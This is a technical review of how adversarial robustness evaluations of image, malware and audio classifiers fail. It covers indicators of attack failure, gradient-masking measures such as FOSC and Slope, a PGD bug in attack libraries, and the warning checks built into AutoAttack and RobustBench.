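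The table below shows the flags each original evaluation raised and the accuracy it found. It also shows the accuracy under two versions of APGD, the AutoAttack attack that sets its step size automatically, and the accuracy after the repairs. The percentages next to I3, I4 and I5 are shares of the 100 images.

| Defense | Flags on original | Original | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
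| Defensive distillation | I1; I6 (10 of 10) | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | I2 (10 of 10); I3 (23%); I4 (11%); I6 (4 of 10) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | I2 (10 of 10); I3 (33%); I4 (90%) | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | I4 (100%); I6 (3 of 10) | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | I4 (74%); I5 (6%); I6 (8 of 10) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
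| JPEG compression, via surrogate | I5 (78%) | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | I4 (100%); I6 (10 of 10) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Some repairs were simple. For distillation, computing the loss from the logits was enough. For ensemble diversity, Pintor and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 100. (They credit I5 with catching this failure, but their results table has the flag under I4, and only I4 fits their explanation that the attack had not converged.) *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* is a defense that detects adversarial examples by how the model behaves around an image. The original attack on it omitted PGD's sign operation, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. Restoring the sign and doubling the steps reduced accuracy from 77% to 1%.

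k-Winners-Take-All needed three repairs. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around the image, returned the best point and ran more steps. I4 still fired on 6% of images afterward, and I6 on two out of ten, so the remaining 9% is probably too high as well.

The JPEG defense raised I1 when attacked directly. Its developers had then used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a model, on the network without compression. Examples that only just fool one model often fail on another. The repaired attack used BPDA to go through the compression and aimed for confident mistakes. It left one image in a hundred correctly classified. (The text of the paper has 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images.)

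Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven evaluations in *Indicators of Attack Failure* because they were already known to be wrong. The seventh was of deep neural rejection, a defense that adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs and that nobody had broken before. Four of the paper's seven authors had helped develop it. The original attack on it also lacked the sign operation and sometimes got trapped in the reject class. With more steps and a loss that avoids that class, the attack reduced accuracy from 75% to 3%.

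The APGD results are the best evidence that the flags are informative, because APGD is a competent attack that nobody had adjusted to these defenses. Ten of its 14 runs raised at least one flag. Nine of those ten left accuracy at least 12 points above the best attack result for the same model, and the tenth, APGD-CE on deep neural rejection, was itself the best. The four runs without flags all came within two points of the best. When APGD-DLR was run on *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, I6 fired on seven images out of ten, which was good reason to distrust the resulting 68% accuracy.

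APGD-DLR also did poorly on deep neural rejection. Its loss was designed to avoid one kind of masking, but this model causes another. Far from the training data, the model gives all classes nearly the same score, so the logit gap that the loss divides by almost disappears and the loss saturates.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the indicators work, because the thresholds for I2 and I4 came from the same models. The experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. An indicator has little to flag when an attack succeeds on every image, and the adversarially trained network was the only image model for which many images survived a sound evaluation.

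### Malware and audio

The indicators need little adjustment outside images. Pintor and colleagues repeated a published attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware from a program's raw bytes. The attack alters a program's structure without changing what it does. Bytes have no natural measure of distance, so for I2 Pintor and colleagues sampled neighbors in the network's internal representation of the bytes. After the attack, MalConv still detected 26% of 100 malicious programs. I1 fired, I3 fired on 12% of the programs, and I6 fired on three out of ten. If the 12% with silent successes were among the 26% counted as detected, returning the best point would reduce the detection rate to 14% without any change to the search. They propose this repair, and BPDA for the network's final sigmoid function, but report no results with the repairs applied.

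Two other evaluations raised no flags. One attacked a linear Android malware detector by adding objects to apps. The detector's accuracy was 58% with 5 additions allowed and zero with 25. The 58% result is a useful second example of a reliable evaluation in which some samples survived the attack, but it is an easy one, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere and a gradient attack is unlikely to go wrong. The other evaluation attacked a network that recognizes four spoken words. The attack changed the spectrogram, converted it back to sound and checked that the new recording still fooled the network, which it did every time.

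### The bug in four attack libraries

Using I3, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks, returned the last point even when an earlier one was adversarial. AutoAttack similarly returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless in a direct attack, but an evaluator who passes the results on to a second model is testing that model on clean images in those cases.

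The bug matters most when the loss is noisy. It caused no silent successes on the adversarially trained network, where PGD made steady progress. On k-Winners-Take-All, I3 flagged 23 of 100 images, so returning the best point would by itself have reduced the reported robust accuracy from 67% to 44%. If a defense makes random choices, a point that fooled the model once may have done so by luck, and the best of many noisy results will often be a lucky one. The evaluator should therefore test the returned point again with new random draws.

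The bug was still in Torchattacks as of July 2026. Its PGD function updates the image for a set number of steps, ten by default, and returns the final image. The loop already computes the logits before each step, so saving a misclassified point would take almost no extra computation. The ten-step default also means I4 will fire on practically every image where the attack makes progress.

The evidence on the other three libraries is less clear. An older TensorFlow version of CleverHans likewise carries only the current point from one step to the next, but later releases may differ. The practice was still common when Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AttackBench* that many implementations typically return only the last sample. Their benchmark avoids the problem by wrapping the target model, recording every query and keeping the best adversarial example, without changing the attack's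 code. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) suggest that such bugs persist because library developers frequently rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. Until a library documents a fix, it is safer to use a wrapper.

### The flags on six robust models

The most disputable result concerns six more models, all from defenses published at leading venues. Five are on the RobustBench leaderboard. Pintor and colleagues attacked each model with APGD-CE and APGD-DLR at 8/255. I6 fired on every model, and they concluded that all these evaluations were unreliable.

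| Model from | I6 failures out of 10 (CE, DLR) | Accuracy at 8/255 (CE, DLR) |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 10, 10 | 90%, 90% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4, 3 | 59%, 55% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 4, 4 | 62%, 57% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4, 3 | 62%, 59% |
| Ding and colleagues | 2, 2 | 47%, 49% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 4, 5 | 64%, 65% |

No other indicator fired on any of them, and Pintor and colleagues did not build better attacks. The natural test is to measure how far the scores fall under a stronger attack. For the five leaderboard models, RobustBench provides such a test with the full AutoAttack suite, run on 10,000 images.

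AutoAttack leaves the Carmon model at about 60% robust accuracy and the Sehwag model at about 57%. In both cases, the stronger of the two APGD attacks did at least as well. The leaderboard lists several versions of the Wu and Rebuffi models, with scores of roughly 56% to 60% and 57% to 67%, and the stronger APGD attack's result for each model falls within its range. Only the Ding model scores clearly lower under AutoAttack, at about 41% against 47% under APGD. With 100 images, a result near 50% has a standard error of five points, so that gap could be partly chance. Oddly, the Ding model had the fewest I6 failures despite having the largest gap.

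Most of the flags on the leaderboard models therefore look like false alarms about the reported accuracy. AutoAttack's scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and three of its four attacks use gradients, so those three could share an undetected fault. But the fourth, Square, uses no gradients, and Pintor and colleagues observe that automated benchmarks mostly lower the accuracy of such models by a small fraction. Nothing suggests that their accuracy would collapse as it did in the seven repaired evaluations.

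The flags may still be correct about the attack, since an unbounded attack did fail on images where success was possible. Adversarial training at 8/255 shapes the loss near each image, and the loss may well flatten farther away, where an unbounded attack has to search. That would trigger I6 without affecting the result at 8/255. The attack's settings may also have caused the failure. On the adversarially trained network in the main experiment, unbounded PGD succeeded on all ten images, using steps large enough to cross the whole brightness range. APGD sets its own step size, which Croce and Hein tie to ε, and Pintor and colleagues do not explain what they used in place of ε when there was no bound.

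The number of I6 failures is not enough to tell a harmless flag from a serious one. The leaderboard models had between two and five failures out of ten, and their scores were roughly correct. Ensemble diversity had three failures, but its accuracy was overstated by 48 points. I4 had also fired in that case, but an I6 flag can be serious even when it fires alone. In the APGD-DLR run on deep neural rejection, only I6 fired, on two images, and accuracy was still 18 points too high. An I6 flag is a reason to try another loss, and the result with that loss is much better evidence than the flag.

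For the Stutz model, the flag probably does indicate a seriously weak attack, though only an adaptive one could settle how robust the model is. The model is not one of the five on RobustBench, its 90% is far above the others, and the unbounded attack failed on all ten images under both losses. Distillation and deep neural rejection showed the same pattern before their accuracy collapsed. The Stutz defense trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial inputs so that it can reject them, and a standard loss is poorly suited to attacking a model that can reject.

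### Using the indicators as a certificate

Pintor and colleagues warn that a run without flags does not rule out a stronger attack. Later users have sometimes treated a clean result as stronger evidence than that. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) trained ordinary networks of three types, each in ten sizes, and found that the larger ones withstood PGD better. None of the six indicators fired, and the study treats this as verification of the attack. It describes the indicators as covering all failures known to date.

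The indicators make some explanations less likely, such as PGD running out of steps on the larger networks. They would not detect an attack that converges on every network but reaches a poor local minimum inside the ε-ball more often on large networks than on small ones. The study also ran AutoAttack, which showed the same advantage for larger networks. This supports the study's conclusion more strongly than the indicators do, because AutoAttack is a different set of attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, and could have contradicted the PGD result.

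## Measures of whether gradients can guide an attack

The indicators I1 and I2 are binary, but masking comes in degrees. Measuring the degree lets an evaluator compare two models, or see masking worsen in one model during training, usually with a small fraction of the compute a strong attack needs. The several existing measures sometimes give conflicting results for the same model, because gradients can fail to guide an attack in different ways and each measure detects only some of them.

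### Comparing the gradient with a measured slope

The finite-difference check tests whether the gradient that the software computes matches the actual slope of the loss. For an input with a single value x, the evaluator runs the model a little above and a little below x and computes

D(h) = (L(x + h) − L(x − h)) / 2h

A useful gradient is close to D(h). Suppose a model rounds its input x to r(x), the nearest tenth, and its loss is L(x) = 3·r(x). The loss rises by 0.3 for every 0.1 that x rises, so its overall slope is 3. But PyTorch gives rounding a derivative of zero, so the computed gradient is 0 at every x.

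| x | h | L(x − h) | L(x + h) | D(h) | Computed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4495 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 150 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 8/255 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

With a tiny h, the check usually misses the fault because both points round to the same value. If the points fall on either side of a jump, the measured slope is 150, which reveals the fault but can't guide an attack. D(h) comes near 3 only when h is about as large as the moves an attack makes, and 3 is also the gradient that BPDA with the identity function would give. A small h is best for a smooth function, but here the evaluator should try several values, up to the perturbation bound.

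A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and checking the gradient for each one takes two runs of the model. It takes less computation to pick a few random directions and compare the measured slope along each with the slope the gradient predicts.

A correct gradient can still be of little help to an attack. DRIFT (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) is a defense that puts a set of small learned filters, used at random, in front of a classifier. Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters so that the gradients through different ones point in different directions. Each filter is differentiable, so a finite-difference check on any one should pass. They argue that the defense therefore doesn't rely on gradient masking, and report that it withstands BPDA and EoT. But differentiability can't rule out that adversarial examples remain, and if they do, the conflicting gradients are themselves a kind of masking.

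Slope, which Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Slope*, makes a similar comparison in the direction an attack would take. It divides the increase in loss that the gradient predicts for one step by the increase that actually occurs:

S(x) = η‖g‖₁ / (L(x + δ) − L(x))

In this version, for the L∞ norm, g is the gradient, η is the step size, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and δ = η·sign(g) is the step. If ‖g‖₁ is 40 and η is 0.01, the predicted increase is 0.4. An actual increase of 0.5 gives a Slope of 0.8, and a decrease of 0.1 gives −4.

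Pintor and colleagues treat values of 1 or more as ideal, values between 0 and 1 as usable, and values of 0 or less as a sign that the attack needs debugging. The top category is too broad, because if the loss in the example rose by only 0.01, Slope would be 40 even though the gradient had predicted 40 times that increase. A value near 1 is better than a very large one. Averages over many images are also unreliable, because the ratio becomes enormous when the actual change is close to zero.

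On the plotted examples, Slope was 1.19 for an adversarially trained network and 0.26 for an undefended one. It was −0.002 for k-Winners-Take-All, which means the loss fell by about 500 times the predicted rise. A network with defensive distillation scored 0.000 with the cross-entropy loss and 1.003 with a loss computed from the logits, so the attacker's choice of loss can determine whether the gradients are useless or nearly perfect.

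### FOSC and SGCS

Both of these measures use the points that an attack visits. The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, who wanted to know how well the attack inside adversarial training had converged. If the attack started at x₀, has reached xₖ and finds the gradient g there, then

FOSC(xₖ) = ε‖g‖₁ − (xₖ − x₀)·g

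FOSC is the most that the loss could still rise within the ε-ball if the loss were linear. Suppose an attack with a bound of 8 has moved three pixels by +8, −4 and −3, and the gradient is now 0.4, −0.5 and −0.2. The first pixel is already at its limit. The second could move 4 further, for a gain of 2.0, and the third could move 5 further, for a gain of 1.0, so FOSC is 3.0. The formula ignores the limits on brightness, so the third pixel would add 1.0 even if it were already black and couldn't get darker.

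An attack that is working properly ends with a first-order stationary condition (FOSC) value near zero. Wang and colleagues sorted PGD examples on CIFAR-10 into 20 groups by FOSC and found a roughly linear relationship, in which groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss. A high value means the attack stopped early or the gradient kept changing direction. However, FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a model whose gradients have vanished also gets the ideal value. FOSC also depends on the scale of the loss, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

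*Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Bae and Yoon, 2021) introduced step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), which measures how consistently the gradient points the same way during an attack. The evaluator records the sign of every pixel's gradient at each step, computes the cosine similarity for every pair of steps and averages the results. If 80% of the signs agree between two steps and 20% differ, the similarity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A value near 1 is desirable, while a value near 0 means that the gradient at one step gives almost no information about the gradient at the next. The cosine is undefined when a gradient is zero, but code that guards against dividing by zero often returns 0, and SGCS then detects vanished gradients that FOSC misses.

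### Five measures on 25 models

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested five measures on CIFAR-10 networks, three of them undefended and 22 defended:

- Gradient norm is the average length of the loss gradient at the clean image.
- FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and ten-step PGD make to an image.
- Linearization error is the relative error in predicting a logit at a changed image from its value and gradient at the clean one.
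- PGD collinearity is the average cosine similarity between consecutive PGD steps.
- Robustness information compares the gradient's direction at the image with its direction at the nearest decision boundary that DeepFool can find.

High values of the three cosine-based measures suggest that gradients can guide an attack, as do low values of the other two. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient to explain why. The loss rises slowly in a robust network, while in one with masked gradients it rises sharply close to the image and then drops, so the gradient is large but is a poor guide for an attack.

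Gomes judged six of the defended networks to be masked, based on several warning signs from Athalye and colleagues and one other, a large gap between one-step and stronger attacks. FGSM–PGD similarity separates these six perfectly from the other 16, with the six scoring at most 0.49 and the rest at least 0.58. Linearization error and PGD collinearity separate them too. Robustness information did worst, perhaps because it depends on how well DeepFool works on each network.

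The table shows four of the networks, with the measures and accuracies at 8/255. Feature Scatter is a published adversarial training method.

| | Trained with PGD | Trained with FGSM at 16/255 | Feature Scatter | Undefended ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 35.0% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 43.0% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 29.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 27.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
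| Gradient norm | 0.020 | 0.742 | 0.021 | 0.068 |
| FGSM–PGD similarity | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Linearization error | 0.43 | 11.28 | 2.01 | 3.85 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The undefended network scores as badly as the masked ones, although PGD breaks it completely. Its loss surface is rough, but adversarial examples are so common that PGD finds them anyway. A bad score is therefore informative only when the attack also fails.

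The scores are also poor predictors of how far PGD overstates robustness. The network trained with FGSM has some of the worst scores, but PGD measures its robustness correctly because only the one-step attack fails. PGD overstates the robust accuracy of the Feature Scatter model by at least 28.5 points, yet that model's scores are much less extreme and its gradient norm looks normal. Gomes validated the measures mainly against the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, so they are best at detecting models on which FGSM fails.

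Gomes also warns that scores vary with the network's architecture and recommends first measuring a known robust network with the same architecture.

### Unstable runs of TRADES

FOSC and SGCS proved useful on TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a penalty, weighted by β, for differences between the model's outputs on the clean image and on an attacked copy. The training attack tries to maximize that difference.

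In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks with identical settings but different random seeds. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under the black-box Square attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with ε = 8/255 and a learning rate of 0.1.

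| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated the problem at β = 3 with the smallest batches, but not at β = 1. With batches of 256, instability occurred on CIFAR-10 in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at higher values. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it occurred in two of three runs at β = 1 and all three at β = 3.

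At β = 3 and a batch size of 256, the unstable runs looked better than the regular ones until a stronger attack was tried:

| Average accuracy | Regular runs | Unstable runs | Repaired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.4% | 54.2% | 52.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| AutoAttack | 20.1% | 12.9% | 20.0% |

A developer who used PGD to choose between these runs would pick an unstable one and overstate its robust accuracy by about 15 points. The largest overestimate was 24 points, at β = 1 with a learning rate that fell during training, where PGD gave 28.8% and AutoAttack gave 4.8%.

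In the unstable run that Li and colleagues plotted, PGD accuracy changed only slightly when the instability began, but FOSC jumped and SGCS moved sharply in the same epoch (one pass through the training images). The loss surface was also visibly jagged. This is good evidence that the measures can reveal masking that PGD accuracy misses, but it comes only from curves for individual runs. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the unstable runs each measure would have detected, or how many regular runs it would have flagged.

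They trace the problem to TRADES's own training attack. In some epochs the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, a sign that it had learned to defeat that attack. Replacing the attack with ordinary PGD removed the instability but reduced clean accuracy to 50.3%. Another known technique for smoothing the loss increased the instability, and all ten runs were unstable at β = 3.

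Some runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large training update, and the remedy imitates this. After each epoch, the program computes FOSC on validation images. If FOSC exceeds a threshold, the program adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It never saves a model from an epoch with a high FOSC. With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy brought the gap between PGD and AutoAttack back to 4.5 points, about the same as in regular runs. It adds little computation because validation already computes the attack.

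### Zero gradients in ordinary ballot classifiers

FOSC would not have helped with the ballot classifiers, because their gradients vanished rather than becoming jagged. The classifiers kept some accuracy even at a bound of 255/255, which exposed the fault. Mahmood and colleagues then looked for exact zeros in the gradient during 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles.

The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks had a zero gradient at the first step on all 1,000 images. A smaller convolutional network trained on the same data had a zero gradient on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on any image.

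The zeros come from the limited range of 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸. On the image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, the wrong class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the software returned exactly zero. On a similar image, logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The resulting gradient is tiny but still usable, because PGD needs only its sign.

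By default, PyTorch also uses a less precise number format for convolutions on NVIDIA hardware, which can make zeros more common. Mahmood and colleagues found that turning this format off makes training about ten times slower and does not fix the problem. They believe they were the first to see masking in models without a defense, though *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) had already listed numerical instability as an unintentional cause.

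Counting zero gradients identifies the fault but doesn't show how much it distorts measured accuracy. The small network that was also trained on ambiguous marks had zero gradients on 498 of the 500 filled bubbles, yet the repair only changed its measured accuracy at 8/255 from 82.5% to 82.4%. The ResNet-20 had zero gradients on only 179 of 1,000 images, but its measured accuracy was about 30 points too high before the repair.

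Several measures would have missed the fault in these networks. Where the gradient is exactly zero, FOSC and the gradient norm are both 0, their best possible value. Even the finite-difference check can pass, because the loss rounds to zero at neighboring points, so the measured slope is also zero. Measuring the slope of the gap between the logits would reveal the fault, and so would I1.

### The 92% figure in Auto-ART

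Auto-ART is an open-source framework that screens a model for gradient masking before it runs compute-heavy attacks. Talluri (2026) writes in the abstract of *AUTO-ART* that this screening gate "correctly identifies gradient masking in 92% of flagged configurations". Read literally, this is the gate's precision, meaning that 92% of its flags are correct. The appendix instead describes recall, with the gate detecting 11 of the 12 configurations that Talluri already counted as masked.

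A flag therefore counted as correct if the configuration was on that list of 12. Talluri does not identify the 12 or explain how they were established to be masked. With so few cases, Talluri's 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. Talluri also chose the gate's main threshold to reach 92% detection on these same configurations, so the result is likely to be worse on new cases.

A gate can have high precision and still miss most masked models. Suppose it examines 100 masked models and some sound ones, and flags 25 models, of which 23 are masked. Its precision is 92%, but it has missed 77 masked models. Precision doesn't include these misses because it is calculated only from flagged models. The detection rate includes misses but not false alarms, so a gate that flagged everything would detect all 12 of Talluri's configurations.

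Talluri's main signal is the average length of the gradient, which is essentially Gomes's gradient norm. Talluri calls it FOSC, but Wang and colleagues defined FOSC differently. The test flags values above 0.1, so a zero gradient passes. In an ablation, this signal alone detected 75% of the masked configurations. The full gate also uses the difference between white-box and black-box results, and a score for how well the network separates the classes internally.

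The only evidence about false alarms comes from ten RobustBench models. The gate flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, 60.27% and 43.21%. Talluri offers no independent evidence that either model masks its gradients. Gomes tested what appears to be the weaker one, a network from Wong and colleagues, and found no sign of masking. Its accuracy was 49.5% under PGD, 42.5% under AutoAttack and 0% under an unbounded attack. If both flags were false alarms, 11 of the gate's 13 known flags (85%) would be correct.

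Gomes also measured a gradient norm of 0.011 for that network, while Talluri measured 0.14. The two probably scaled the loss or the pixels differently, which would make a fixed threshold of 0.1 meaningless unless the gradient computation is specified exactly. A fair test of the gate would use masked models that were not used to set the threshold, and enough sound models to measure false alarms.

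## Warnings built into AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack checks for several problems every time it runs, whereas an evaluator has to choose to compute a measure like FOSC. AutoAttack's developers added these checks in September 2021, according to the project news on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Five checks look for models that AutoAttack's fixed settings don't suit, and a sixth compares the results of its attacks.

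### Five checks on the model

| Check | What AutoAttack examines | Fires when | Message to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | Several runs of the model on the same images | The outputs differ between runs | Use the randomized version |
| Probabilities | The model's outputs | They lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 | Make sure the model returns logits |
| Zero gradients | The gradient for each image | Any gradient is exactly zero | Gradient attacks may be unreliable |
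| Optimization at inference | What the model computes while classifying | It calculates gradients of its own | AutoAttack may be insufficient |
| Too few classes | The number of classes | There are fewer wrong classes than targets | The targeted attacks don't fit |

All but the zero-gradient check run before the first attack, on a single batch of images (250 by default).

The first check exists because AutoAttack has two versions. The standard version runs four attacks. The version for randomized defenses, "rand", runs only APGD, with two losses, and averages 20 gradients at each step (EoT). The check can also catch a PyTorch model mistakenly left in training mode, which may keep switching off random units.

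The second check detects models that output softmax probabilities instead of logits. When such a model is confident, its probabilities barely change as the image changes, so the gradient is tiny or rounds to zero. The DLR loss doesn't help because it only cancels a rescaling of the logits. This is usually easy to fix by removing the last layer before attacking.

The zero-gradient check resembles indicator I1, and like I1 it misses gradients that exist but are misleading. The check for optimization would miss a defense that searches for a cleaner image by trial and error, without computing any gradients.

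The last check is on the number of classes. The targeted attacks aim at nine wrong classes, so the model needs at least ten. The DLR loss also uses the third-highest logit, which a two-class model like the ballot classifiers doesn't have.

Each of these checks writes a line to the log, and the attacks then start as usual. With too few classes, the program will probably crash later, when an attack tries to use a class that doesn't exist. AutoAttack's main function returns the adversarial images, and RobustBench's returns two accuracies, so a script that saves only those results loses the warnings. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, call the randomness warning easy to miss. They had themselves applied AutoAttack to randomized defenses without knowing that it can fail, and they write that other users may do the same.

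### The Square rule and the leaderboard

AutoAttack's sixth check runs after the last attack, a black-box attack called Square. It prints a warning if Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached. Each attack in the suite runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so any further drop comes from images that Square broke and every gradient attack missed. The check therefore automates one of the five warning signs and compares the attacks image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

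The rule's strictness depends on the number of test images. Square must break at least 21 images that the other attacks missed if the test uses 10,000 images, but only one if it uses 100.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) introduced the rule in *RobustBench* because of k-Winners-Take-All. Square lowered that model's accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. Running Square with 30 random restarts instead of one then reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, so the warning was correct and the first figure was much too high.

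RobustBench also refuses entries that AutoAttack is likely to misjudge. It accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- **Their gradients are generally not zero.** Otherwise the evaluator needs black-box attacks, which are usually weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardize.
- **Their output is deterministic.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, EoT doesn't always compensate, and the definition of robust accuracy itself changes when the same image can get different answers.
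- **They run no optimization loop while classifying.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive, and attacks on these defenses usually need losses designed by hand.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred leaving out some defenses to drastically overestimating their robustness. They say they will lift the rules if reliable standard attacks appear.

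In 2021, k-Winners-Take-All was the only flagged entry. As of April 2026, RobustBench flagged two of the 99 entries on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which uses a bound of 8/255. It listed the flag as "unknown" for another 32, nearly all of them from 2020 or earlier. On the corresponding CIFAR-100 leaderboard, it flagged none of the 38 entries and listed six as unknown. These flags are far rarer than warnings from I6, which fired on all five leaderboard models that Pintor and colleagues tested.

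The leaderboards also give the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached, so readers can check how well the flag predicts overestimates. On CIFAR-10, the two flagged entries have the largest gaps between AutoAttack's figure and the lowest known one, at 11.1 and 7.1 points. Only two of the 65 unflagged entries have a gap of more than half a point. The flag's apparent accuracy partly reflects which entries people have tested further, because RobustBench invites adaptive attacks on flagged entries in particular, and for many others the lowest known figure is AutoAttack's own.

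The two unflagged exceptions both use MeanSparse, a method that sparsifies the internal features of an already trained network. CIFAR-100 has a third MeanSparse entry. The flagged entry with the 7.1-point gap also modifies an existing network, by adding a neural ODE, a block that solves a differential equation. The table compares each of these four entries with the network it started from.

| Addition | Flagged | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
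|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | No | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet, CIFAR-10 | No | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | No | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Every addition appears to improve robust accuracy by one to five points under AutoAttack, but every modified network is less robust than the original under the best known attack. Evaluators found this with standard techniques. For the neural ODE, they transferred adversarial examples made on the original network, and for MeanSparse, they ran APGD with BPDA.

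The flag missed the three MeanSparse entries. Such misses matter on a leaderboard, where a gain of one or two points can look like progress. Square probably didn't find enough of the remaining adversarial examples in its 5,000 queries per image. The flag depends on a black-box attack beating gradient attacks, which is hard when masking is mild because the gradient attacks still work fairly well.

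### How to defeat a fixed suite

Tramèr and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that no fixed suite could replace adaptive attacks. Reviewers had offered AutoAttack as a counterexample, and they replied with a recipe for fooling it. Take a defense on which the query-based attacks already fail, and add a component that masks gradients, such as a layer that rounds its inputs. The gradient attacks now fail as well, so the whole suite fails, although an adaptive attacker can easily get around the added layer. (They counted FAB as query-based. It actually uses gradients, so the added layer would hinder it too, which makes the recipe easier to follow.)

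They also attributed AutoAttack's good record to the defenses it had evaluated, most of which used adversarial training. Adversarial training changes how a network learns but not how it classifies, so a standard attack usually suffices. Five of the 13 defenses they broke detected adversarial examples instead. Attacking a detector requires a suitable loss, which AutoAttack cannot design.

AutoAttack's zero-gradient check would probably catch a rounding layer, and RobustBench would reject the model. Boytsov and colleagues found a way to mask gradients without making them zero. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which carries the input image directly to its output and normally helps gradients flow. The researchers froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at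 most one epoch and with a very small learning rate. The trained denoiser barely changes an image, but it masks gradients severely. They documented this effect on three datasets but did not fully explain it.

Boytsov and colleagues also wanted to defeat black-box attacks, so they built random ensembles, which choose one of three models at random each time they receive an image. The next table shows how the two components work separately and together for ResNet-18 classifiers with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The BPDA attack skips the front end when computing gradients.

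| Model | No attack | PGD | Square | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| Single with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Of the two attacks, the front end stops only PGD and randomness stops only Square. PGD still works despite the randomness because the three models share an architecture and the same adversarial examples fool all of them. An ensemble with front ends combines both defenses, so it stops both attacks despite having almost no real robustness.

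The effect was even larger when the underlying classifiers had some adversarial training at a bound of 2/255. Boytsov and colleagues attacked 500 images at 8/255 and recorded the accuracy left after each successive attack. They added Square to the ensemble's evaluation because AutoAttack's rand version doesn't include it.

| Accuracy after | Single model | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 94.4% |
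| APGD, cross-entropy | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| FAB | 92.4% | not run |
| Square | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Separate transfer attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The transfer attack runs APGD on the classifier without its front end, then feeds the resulting images to the full model. The attack works because the front end barely changes images.

AutoAttack's warnings would work on the single model. Square lowers its accuracy by 51.4 points, more than 250 times the threshold, so a user would at least learn that the 41.0% figure can't be trusted. The model also appears to satisfy all three of RobustBench's conditions, so the Square flag would be the safeguard on RobustBench.

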